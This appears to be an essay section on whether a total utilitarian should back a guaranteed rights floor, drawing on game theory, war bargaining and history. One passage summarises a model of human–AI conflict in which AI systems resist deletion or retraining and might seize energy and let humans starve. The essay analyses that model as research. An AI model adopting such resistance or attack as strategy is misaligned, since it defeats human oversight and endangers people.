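The evidence on machines is mixed. Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported in 2025 that people distrust artificial advisers who give utilitarian advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, people who received advice from a robot often doubted that it understood morality, even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "He only sees the end goal." But *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites studies in which people found utilitarian choices more acceptable from a robot than from a human. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared advice from GPT-4 with that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Given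 a direct choice, 57% of participants preferred GPT-4's advice. People can ignore advice, though, which makes it much easier to accept than force.

None of these experiments compared a guarantee that a legislature could repeal with one that nobody could repeal. The investors were deciding whether to risk a few cents on a stranger they would never meet again. Their choices are some evidence that people dislike depending on someone who might sacrifice them, but we can't tell from them how permanent a protection must be for people to feel safe.

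### How many exceptions can trust survive?

According to the MIT notes, ordinary promises already allow exceptions. If I promise to meet you for lunch and stop on the way to save a drowning child, you won't think my promises are worthless. So trust doesn't generally require rules without exceptions. The useful question is how likely an exception can be before people stop relying on the rule.

Suppose an exile is deciding whether to go home after a new government promises not to torture anyone. Living safely at home would be 10 units better for him than staying abroad, and being tortured would be 990 units worse. If the chance of torture is *r*, he should return only if 10(1 − *r*) is greater than 990*r*, so *r* must be below 1%. If the promise were about his pension, and breaking it would leave him only 30 units worse off, he could accept a risk of almost 25%. Exceptions to guarantees against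 torture and killing therefore have to be very rare if people are to rely on them, while guarantees against smaller losses can have more exceptions.

A government's exceptions can be extremely rare across the population and still destroy the trust of the people the guarantee was written for. Suppose a government tortures 100 people a year in a country of ten million, and only when the expected benefits clearly outweigh the harms. The average risk is one in 100,000 a year. But if all 100 come from a group of 1,000 returned exiles, each of them faces a 10% risk every year, ten times what our exile could accept for his whole stay.

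Stating the exceptions publicly helps if people can tell whether an exception applies to them. A bar on forced medical treatment might exclude people who test positive for a listed infectious disease, provided an independent laboratory confirms the test. Everyone else then knows that the guarantee still covers them. If the stated exception is "where the general welfare requires it", nobody can tell whether they are safe. Everett and colleagues suggest a related reason why people may trust those who endorse flat rules. Someone who never intends to lie gives up little by condemning all lies, while someone who does intend to lie would rather keep a more flexible morality that can excuse him. Similarly, a government that accepts a narrow, checkable exception gives its critics a clear standard for catching it if it cheats.

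*Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, also by Adrian Piper, describes how this would work in Henry Sidgwick's ideal community of utilitarians. Whenever breaking a rule was justified, people would add a qualifying clause to it, and anyone who knew what a person had done would also know why. Nobody would need to list the exceptions in advance, because everyone would reach the same verdict. Real people disagree about how to calculate utility, so they do need to list the exceptions in advance.

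Repeal is also an exception, but it usually comes with a warning. Suppose the exile's government can lift the ban on torture only through two votes held five years apart. If the first vote passes, he can leave again, at a loss of perhaps 40 units. He should then be willing to return as long as the chance of repeal is below 20%, provided he trusts the government to obey the ban in the meantime. A slow procedure gives someone who can leave most of the protection of a permanent guarantee. It gives much less to someone who can't leave, or to a group that has given up the means of protecting itself, as groups that hand over power often have. A repeal clause may also make people uneasy for reasons that an estimate of *r* doesn't capture, and a total utilitarian has to count that unease even if she thinks it is exaggerated.

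### Can a total utilitarian sincerely make the offer?

Suppose a government of total utilitarians offers a rights floor, and everyone knows that it values the floor only for its effects. Its ministers may honestly believe that they will never have a reason to break it. But everyone can see that they would break it if doing so did more good, even after counting all the damage to trust, and that this damage is smallest when nobody finds out. A spotless public record would therefore reassure people only a little, since the government would have the same record if it broke the guarantee only in secret.

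The ministers could answer that it was right to adopt a disposition to keep the guarantee, and therefore right to act on it. David Gauthier defended a similar view about rational choice, and Parfit (2001) illustrates what it implies. In his example, you threaten people with bombs to get what you want, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats, because that is the best way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for me to ignore you, although I know that you will kill us both. Most people would hand over the coconut, and a total utilitarian should find the ministers' answer as unconvincing as Gauthier's view.

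She can still make two sincere offers. She can give a forecast, explaining why she thinks a true exception is extremely unlikely and why she would be very reluctant to act on one. Or she can visibly give up control of the decision, for instance by putting an independent court in charge of the prisons. If that arrangement works, her reasons for offering the floor no longer matter to the people it protects, just as a lender who can take a borrower's house if he fails to pay doesn't need to know whether he is honest.

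The argument from trust gives total utilitarians a stronger reason to entrench rights than it gives people who value rights for their own sake, because others can foresee when a utilitarian would want to break them. But a guarantee that the government cannot change could still let the people it covers waive or amend it. Investors in the soldier experiments did not withdraw their trust from a partner who would kill a man at his own request, and someone who is afraid of being sacrificed has little reason to fear an exception that only she can grant.

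Giving this power to a whole group is harder, because a majority could sign away the protection of a few members. The holders must also be able to refuse. A government that wanted to end the guarantee could threaten or bribe them until they agreed, and holders who expect this may feel safer with a guarantee that nobody, including themselves, can change.

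## The argument from conflict: guarantees that make a transfer of power safe to accept

The argument from conflict is that an enforceable rights floor makes it safe for a group to give up power, and that a total utilitarian should support the floor because it reduces total welfare less than a war would. A group that still holds power can fight to keep it, so it has more to bargain with than an exile who is deciding whether to go home and can't make the government keep its promises. If the group expects to be defenceless after giving up power, fighting may be its best choice, even though a war would be ruinous for everyone.

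### How two sides can miss a deal they both want

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some division of what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One is that leaders bluff and misjudge each other. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone but fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

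Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight. They can promise to leave each other alone, but neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed first will be dead and unable to retaliate.

A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger. The other side may attack while it still can. Fearon argues that it does so because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an invasion. In 1914, the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there without a war, and everyone knew that it would. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it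 caused the First World War by itself. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it couldn't trust Stalin not to use them to demand more.

Economists call a closely related problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best now but will no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from building there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses are standing, the defences are worth their cost, so a government that cares about its citizens will pay for them. People expect this, so they build there despite the announcement.

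The government in this example is well-meaning and makes no mistakes, and people don't believe it because they know it will always do what is best from then on. A total utilitarian government that offers a rights floor to a group about to become powerless is in the same position. By the time it has to honour the floor, the war the floor was meant to prevent will no longer be possible.

### A worked example

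Suppose an old elite and a group of newcomers share an income of 1 unit a year, and each side values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today. All their present and future income is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units today. If the elite fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of the income. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units a year to each side, or 4 in total. From next year, the newcomers will be strong enough to take everything without a fight.

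The newcomers would like to avoid the war, but the most they can hand over while the elite can still enforce the deal is this year's whole income, worth 1. The elite won't believe any promise about later years, so it compares that 1 with the 4 it expects from war, and fights. The war leaves the two sides 2 units worse off in total.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Peace produces more than the sum of what each side can secure by force, and bargaining fails if the rising side's power grows by more than this surplus in one period. In the example, the newcomers can secure 4 units now and 10 next year, worth 9 today. Their power therefore grows by 5, while the surplus from peace is only 2.

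Now suppose somebody can enforce a guarantee. If the elite takes all of this year's income and a share *s* of every later year's, the deal is worth 1 + 9*s* to it. That matches the 4 it expects from war when *s* is one third. The newcomers then keep two thirds of the income from next year on, which is worth 6 to them, more than the 4 they could expect from fighting. If the elite were more patient, valuing next year's income at 0.99 of this year's, it would need a share of about 39%.

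The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the elite's prospects declined over five years instead of one, so that fighting was worth 4 this year, then 3.34, 2.60, 1.78, 0.87 and finally nothing. The newcomers could keep the peace without any guarantee by handing over nearly all the income each year until the elite had no power left, since each payment would make up for that year's loss of power. So a slow transition can be peaceful and still leave the losers with nothing. The argument from conflict gives a total utilitarian no reason to object to that, so she would have to rely on the arguments from error and trust.

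### Who accepts a thin floor

One third of everything forever is much more than a rights floor. The elite needs that much because the example assumes that twice as much income is worth twice as much to it.

Suppose instead that the elite's members mainly want to stay alive, keep their homes and see their children grow up, so that a thousandth of the income would give them 90% of the value of owning all of it. War still gives them only an even chance of winning, so it is worth at most half the full value, which is less than the guaranteed thousandth. They would fight only if they thought their chance of winning was above 90%.

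This result depends on war being a gamble. If the elite could be sure of holding 40% of the country behind a defensible border, it would value that at more than 90%, and a thin floor would not tempt it unless the war would harm it in some other way. A thin floor can still secure peace with the many people who are easily satisfied and might lose everything, but not with a movement that wants to convert the whole world or leaders who care most about outranking everyone else. A faction of committed total utilitarians would be among the hardest to satisfy, since they could always use twice the resources to produce roughly twice the well-being.

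A floor may still help when the leaders are ambitious, because they need followers. Soldiers who are sure of decent treatment after a defeat have less reason to die for a general who wants to stay in power. If the leaders' army consists of machines, this advantage disappears.

A guarantee also can't help when the two sides disagree about who would win. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) lists time inconsistency as one of four reasons why rational actors fight, alongside private information, stakes that can't be divided and the cost of keeping the peace. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. If the elite in the example thought it had a 90% chance of winning, it would value war at 7.2 and demand 69% of all later income. The newcomers, who still thought the odds were even, would rather fight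 than pay that. People disagree widely about what advanced AI will be able to do, so this could easily happen in the transition.

### Votes and royal debts

In much of nineteenth-century Europe, the poor could threaten the rich only occasionally, when hunger or news of a revolution abroad brought them onto the streets. The rich could promise to tax themselves more, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once the crowds went home. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that this is why elites gave poorer men the vote, so that these men could influence taxes in quiet years too. Powell shows that the mechanism in their model also causes preventive wars.

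Earl Grey, whose government passed Britain's Reform Act in 1832 after serious riots, said he was reforming "to preserve, not to overthrow". Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Germany built a welfare state before it became a full democracy because its workers were organised enough to pose a permanent threat, which made the elite's promises credible without a transfer of power.

Other scholars doubt that fear was the main cause. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate for their own benefit, because politicians who had to please more voters would spend less on favours and more on public goods such as sewers and clean water. The timing doesn't always fit the threat theory either. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, held their last great demonstration in 1848, but Parliament didn't extend the franchise again until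 1867. Adam Przeworski's comparison of many countries, *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), gives the theory some support. He found that votes for poorer men tended to follow unrest, while votes for women had more to do with competition between parties.

Even if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the poor got a share of power rather than a guaranteed minimum. Voters can defend their other rights, while people who hold only a promise of decent treatment depend on whoever has to keep it. But people can also lose their share of power while the law still guarantees it. In 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred states from denying men the vote because of their race. The amendment was never repealed or made easier to repeal, but after federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, nobody enforced it and the southern states found ways around it. In Louisiana, the number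 of Black registered voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

England after 1688 is the best-known case of a ruler's promises becoming believable. Charles II had stopped payments to his bankers in 1672, and lenders could do little about it. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution changed this by giving Parliament control over taxes, making judges harder to dismiss and showing kings that they could lose the throne. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

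Critics have weakened this story considerably. Gregory Clark found that private investors' returns on land did not shift around 1688, which suggests that property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades afterwards and changed mainly in response to wars. David Stasavage argues that lenders trusted the government most when the Whigs, the party many of them supported, were in power.

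If Stasavage is right, lenders relied more on who held power than on the wording of the settlement, which Parliament could have repealed by a simple majority. Both cases suggest that people accept a guarantee when someone who shares their interests can enforce it, but neither shows that they need one that nobody can repeal.

### Trade as a substitute for trust

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to humans and AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their makers didn't intend. Under present law a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them. A system that wants to achieve its goals therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to disable it before it can. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves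 it alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein add that the company gets most of the benefit of shutting a system down, while everybody bears the risk of retaliation.

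They first ask whether basic negative rights would help, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. If these rights guaranteed the AIs 1,500 even when people exploited them, the AIs would do better to obey than to attack, and people would get 3,500. But this fails if the numbers change slightly, for example if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs need at least 1,000 to obey, which leaves people no more than 2,999. People would then get more by leaving the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack. The promise is also hard to believe, because whatever the AIs gain from it, people lose. If people expect the AIs to grow stronger, they also have Fearon's reason to strike first.

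This is a serious objection to a rights floor, since most of its guarantees are negative rights too. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. A mutual promise not to attack would be useless as a contract, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack, and trading can continue.

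The model is less reassuring than it first appears, partly because it ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, even an endless series has a limited total value. At 3 units a trade, the total exceeds 5,000 only if each trade is worth more than 99.94% of the previous one. If the two sides trade every day, they can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still reach that total. If they trade once a year, they have to be almost perfectly patient, unless the trades become more valuable over time.

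Salib and Goldstein also describe cooperation as the dominant strategy once trade is possible, but it isn't dominant under their own payoffs. If one side attacks, the other gets nothing by continuing to trade and 1,000 by attacking too. Either peace or war can therefore be stable, depending on which one each side expects from the other. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. The required chance falls to one in six if trade is worth 10,000 and rises to 91% if trade is worth only 5,100. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help by giving both sides the same expectations about what the other will do.

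The most serious difficulty is that the weaker side must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could be useful to AIs that are better than them at everything, just as a busy tax lawyer pays an accountant to prepare her tax return. If the AIs are short of computer chips, they benefit from paying people to maintain the servers, which frees the chips for work the AIs value more. But if they are short of energy, they gain nothing by hiring workers who also need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the AIs would then do best to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Their argument also leaves out AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably.

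Few people have tested the model so far. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that builds on it, says there is almost no other formal work on conflict between people and advanced AI. Salib and Goldstein think it an advantage that their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. But a total utilitarian has to consider that question, because if AIs have well-being, their gains and losses count towards the total.

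The sample floor omits property and contract rights, and the model is a good reason to add them, because people who trade with the powerful are safer than people who only receive from them. But the floor matters most to people who have nothing left to trade, and this argument gives the stronger side no reason to keep its promise to them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

People can insure each other against fire only while nobody knows whose house will burn down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to rival powers during the rapid technological change that advanced AI might bring. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of becoming dominant and ending up with 10,000, leaving the other with 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

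Forethought assumes that each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally. An even chance of 1 or 10,000 units is then worth the same as a certain 100, so either side would do as well with a guaranteed 1% of the prize as with the gamble, and far better with an even split. If they valued resources linearly, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, and they would gain nothing from the split except avoiding any losses from the race.

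The longer the two sides wait to negotiate, the less the eventual loser can ask for. By the time one side's chance of winning has fallen to 10%, it would settle for about 2.5 units, while its rival would insist on at least 3,981. Once everyone knows who has won, the winner doesn't need to offer anything. Harsanyi imagined people choosing without knowing their own position, and real governments may come fairly close to that for a short time, before it's clear who is likely to win. That period is therefore the best time to agree on a generous floor.

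Forethought gives impartial reasons to want such a deal too. A single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone, while two independent powers can be compared and can trade with each other. Forethought also describes private deals that might suit a total utilitarian well. Suppose Annie values resources almost linearly and Bob doesn't. Each will own either 10 units or 10,000, with even odds, depending on whether space is opened to private owners. If Annie gives Bob 5 units in the poorer future and he gives her 2,000 in the richer one, Bob's prospects become worth as much to him as a guaranteed 346 units, up from 316, and Annie gains almost 1,000 units on average. A total utilitarian could take Annie's side of the deal, guaranteeing cautious people a minimum in exchange for more influence over the futures where most is at stake.

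One worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought recalls the vouchers that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s, each representing a share of the national wealth. Most people needed the money and had no experience of shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. One of Forethought's proposed safeguards is to let nobody stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, so that they couldn't sell the other 90%. This is a reason to limit people's freedom to waive the guarantees that protect them, because desperate people will sell protections they badly need.

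### Holding the stronger side to its word

An agreement made early must still hold when one side no longer needs it. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, addresses a related problem. The more radically AI might change who holds economic or political power, the more reason people have to agree in advance, but the harder it is to foresee what the agreement should contain. The report aims to give drafters legal tools for keeping to their original intentions despite this uncertainty. Its subtitle calls the method "constrained temporal decision transmission", which roughly means leaving a decision to people in the future while limiting what they may decide.

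Some legal devices already work this way. Trustees can decide how to spend a fund, but only for the benefit of the people named in the trust. An option contract fixes a price today for something the holder may want to buy in ten years. International law lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties didn't foresee, so a treaty on a rights floor should say explicitly that it is meant to apply after one side has become dominant. Otherwise a state could use the transition as an excuse to withdraw.

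These devices help parties who disagree honestly about what a deal requires, or who have to obey a court. They can't restrain a government or company that is stronger than every court. For that, Forethought considers four kinds of arrangement:

- The two sides grow in step, watch each other and retaliate against small violations before either can win outright. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly like this.
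- Each side puts AI systems in charge of some of its own forces or assets, with instructions to punish a violation even if its own leaders object.
- Both sides contribute to an impartial military run by AI systems that they have designed together to enforce the agreement.
- The two sides merge important functions until neither can easily manage alone, as the members of the European Union have partly done.

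Each has an obvious weakness. A country could build a decisive weapon in secret, and it is hard to check that a rival's machines will punish their own side. In the past, a police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI might resist capture, if engineers can give it exactly the goals they intend. Staying ready to retaliate is also expensive, and Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than eliminating it. The machines would also have to be working before the balance of power shifted, which would leave little time to test them. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that a deal between great powers could hold, though more hopeful than not.

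A guarantee of a small share needs much less enforcement than an equal division of the world. In the worked example, newcomers who broke a guarantee of one third would gain income worth 3.3 units, but breaking a guarantee of one thousandth would gain them only 0.01. Modest penalties, or a little concern for the losers, could outweigh a gain that small. If one side got 99.99% of everything, as in a division discussed in the next section, it would have very little to gain by taking the rest. Deals with easily satisfied groups therefore require smaller concessions, and the stronger side has less reason to break them than deals with groups that demand a large share.

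But the stronger side may have other reasons to break the deal. In July 1918, as enemy troops approached Yekaterinburg, the Bolsheviks shot the former tsar and his family. Keeping them alive would have required almost no resources, but their rescue might have strengthened the Bolsheviks' enemies. A guarantee of survival is most at risk while the people it protects could still return to power.

A total utilitarian may also come to want the promise broken. Before Augusto Pinochet left the presidency of Chile in 1990, his regime passed an amnesty that covered many of its worst crimes, and he later became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution. Chilean courts removed that immunity in 2000, when the army was no longer likely to seize power again. Many people thought this was simply justice, but other rulers deciding whether to step down could see it, and some may have stayed in power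 longer as a result. A total utilitarian would have to count the victims of those regimes as well as the good that the prosecution did in Chile.

The groups giving up power need to know that the other side can't repeal the guarantee on its own. As with the argument from trust, a guarantee that changes only with the free consent of the people it protects would assure them of this as well as a permanent one. Their consent will mean little if they no longer have the power to refuse, but making the guarantee unamendable wouldn't give them that power either.

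## What a floor costs a total utilitarian

Most people would think a group gives up very little by promising its defeated rivals a thousandth of all future income. A total utilitarian measures the loss by how much well-being the same resources could have produced elsewhere, which could be enormous if people or machines ever settle other star systems.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many human lives the unused energy of the stars could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. On these figures the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ human lives every century, so each second of delay in settling it loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. Bostrom's more cautious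 estimate leaves out simulated people and assumes that ten billion biological humans could live around each star. Each second of delay would then still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

This looks like an argument for haste and against any floor that slows expansion. *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that even an AI with the right values might endanger people on Earth, because the benefit of settling space quickly could vastly outweigh their welfare.

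Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should put safety well ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last for years or decades. If the resources will support lives for a billion years, raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of use.

Suppose that protecting the people on Earth delayed expansion by a century. The delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁸ for every person it protected. But a century is a ten-millionth of a billion years, so a total utilitarian should accept the delay if it raised the chance of expanding at all by even one in ten million.

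Many writers use "astronomical waste" more loosely than Bostrom did. According to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*, they usually mean the value lost if humanity never expands, or expands badly. A rights floor could cause either kind of loss. A floor that only slows expansion loses little value, but one that permanently changes what people may do with resources could lose a great deal.

### Three ways to divide the future

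Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such beings may one day exist. They call them super-beneficiaries, meaning beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do.

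Shulman and Bostrom expect the most likely candidates to be digital minds, or conscious software, if software can be conscious. The energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. A digital mind might also run fast enough to experience thousands of years in a single year. And it might feel much more pleasure than we do, since its engineers would not have to copy the balance of pain and pleasure that we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end all our chances of having children, while no single meal improves those chances as much.

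If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare this outcome with two others:

| Policy | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| A: all resources to humans | very little | 100% |
| B: all resources to super-beneficiaries | 100% | nothing, if humanity dies out |
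| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | about 99.99% | perhaps 90% or more |

If the two sides gambled on an even chance of A or B, each could expect about half of what it wanted. Both would do much better with C for certain, and agreeing on C could also keep the peace.

The 90% figure is the weakest part of the comparison. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain it, although they presumably assume that extra resources do people less and less good once they are rich. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that advanced technology might let people spend vast resources on longer lives and greater mental powers, with no obvious point at which the benefits would diminish. If so, people might value a 0.01% share at far less than 90%. The total utilitarian's figure doesn't depend on this,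 so C would be just as good by her standards but might no longer satisfy anyone else.

The post also warns against confusing a large population with an efficient one. Trillions of digital minds would have a great deal of well-being in total, but they are super-beneficiaries only if they get more well-being than people do from each unit of resources. If they were only twice as efficient, a floor that left 0.01% of resources to humans would reduce attainable value by 0.005%, and if they were no more efficient, it would not reduce it at all.

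In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a much smaller reserve. He imagined an AI that turns the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and probably kills everyone in the process. He would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and convert the other hundred billion galaxies. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. The Milky Way would then be one part in 20 billion, while Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% would be two million galaxies. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) defend the general idea of preserving the Earth and its surroundings while optimising everything else. The preserved area could be as small as the solar system.

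Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replies that a tiny fraction can still be an enormous loss. The reserve affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the amount of pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Haggstrom compares this to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits he would prefer the reserve too, but he doesn't think this preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

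This objection succeeds against a total utilitarian. If she could choose between the two outcomes and nothing else depended on her choice, she would have to give up the Milky Way. The fraction's small size matters to her only if keeping the reserve makes the other galaxies more likely to be used well.

### When a floor pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance of a good future without the floor and *p* + *d* the chance with it. Let *c* be the fraction of attainable value that the floor costs, and count a bad future as worth nothing. The expected value is then *p* without the floor and (*p* + *d*)(1 − *c*) with it, so the floor raises expected value if

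*c* < *d*/(*p* + *d*).

If the chance of a good future without the floor is 50%, this gives:

| Share of attainable value the floor costs | Increase in the chance of a good future needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One galaxy in 20 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.51 percentage points |
| 10% | 5.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 50 percentage points |

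Suppose a good future has a 50% chance without a floor. A floor that reduces the value of a good future by 0.01% is then worth having if it prevents a catastrophe in just over one of every 20,000 possible futures. A floor that halves the value would have to make a good future certain just to break even. More generally, if the chance of a good future without a floor is *p*, no floor is worth having if it reduces the value by more than 1 − *p*, even if it removes all risk. A total utilitarian who is already 90% confident of a good future should therefore reject any floor that reduces its value by more than 10%, while someone who thinks the chances are poor could accept a much larger loss.

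Nobody has measured *d*, and it could be negative. A floor that covered only humans might give digital minds a reason to fight. If a floor would sacrifice very little value, the size of *d* hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the floor would make a good future more or less likely.

A generous floor also has to do better than a minimal one. Suppose a minimal floor reduces the value of a good future by 0.01% and raises its chance from 50% to 60%, while a more generous floor reduces the value by 10% and raises the chance to 65%. If a good future without a floor has a value of 1, both are better than no floor, but the minimal one has an expected value of about 0.6 and the generous one only 0.585. The generous floor would have to raise the chance to almost 67% to be the better choice.

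### Fixed, per-head and veto guarantees

The share of output that a guarantee takes can change greatly over time, depending on what it promises. Suppose a government promises everyone now alive a fixed amount of food, shelter and medicine, and this takes 10% of the world's output. If output doubles ten times, the promise takes about 0.01%. If it doubles thirty times, the promise takes less than one part in ten billion. The share would never shrink if the government instead promised everyone a tenth of the average income, because the amount promised would grow with output.

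A per-head floor guarantees each claimant a set amount, however many claimants there are. If the floor initially takes 0.01% of a fixed stock of resources, it takes everything after the number of claimants has doubled about 13.3 times. Human populations take decades to double, but digital minds can copy themselves as fast as hardware becomes available. If they doubled every month, the floor would use up everything in just over a year. Growth in resources prevents this only if it keeps pace with the number of claimants.

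This is a problem for equal stipends. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds had an equal claim to it, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money by who would benefit most would not keep the humans alive either, since the same sum might support a human for a day or a digital mind for a year.

The objection in the forum post is that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people, and few regard this as unfair to everyone else, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. That would protect humans for longer, but total claims would still grow. Suppose a digital mind costs 1/120 as much to support as a human, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example of the month and the year. If there were as many digital minds as humans when the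 human floor took 0.01%, digital claims alone would use up everything after about 20 doublings instead of 13.

A total utilitarian can accept spending resources on digital minds, but she may object to spending more on each one than produces the greatest total well-being. Suppose that a life with *r* units of resources has a well-being of √*r* − 1, and that there are 3,600 units to share. The greatest total is 900, which comes from 900 lives with 4 units and a well-being of 1 each. A floor of 9 units allows only 400 lives, each with a well-being of 2, for a total of 800. This floor doubles the well-being of each life but reduces the total by 11%. A floor of 16 units would reduce it by 25%, and a floor of 4 units or less wouldn't reduce it at all.

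Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on creating claimants. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. Similar rules for digital minds would stop per-head claims from growing without limit. But they would also prevent some lives that a total utilitarian would want to exist, so she should want the limits to be as loose as the budget allows.

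A veto guarantee lets someone block certain actions. It may use almost no resources, but the value lost depends on what it blocks. An individual's right to refuse surgery blocks very little, while a permanent ban on creating digital minds could block nearly everything a total utilitarian hopes for. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated lives a century, or 10²³ biological humans. If their lives are equally good, a permanent ban would leave about one part in 10¹⁵ of the attainable value.

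No increase in safety could justify that ban unless the chance of a good future without it were below one in 10¹⁵. Doubts about whether software can be conscious strengthen the case for the ban only slightly. Even with a 1% chance that it can, digital lives would still offer 10¹³ times more expected value. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own, but a total utilitarian also has to count the lives those beings would have had.

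A total utilitarian could still support a temporary ban. A hundred-year ban would lose about a ten-millionth of what could be achieved over a billion years. If people used the time to find out whether digital minds are conscious, and so avoided filling the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, the benefit would easily outweigh that loss.

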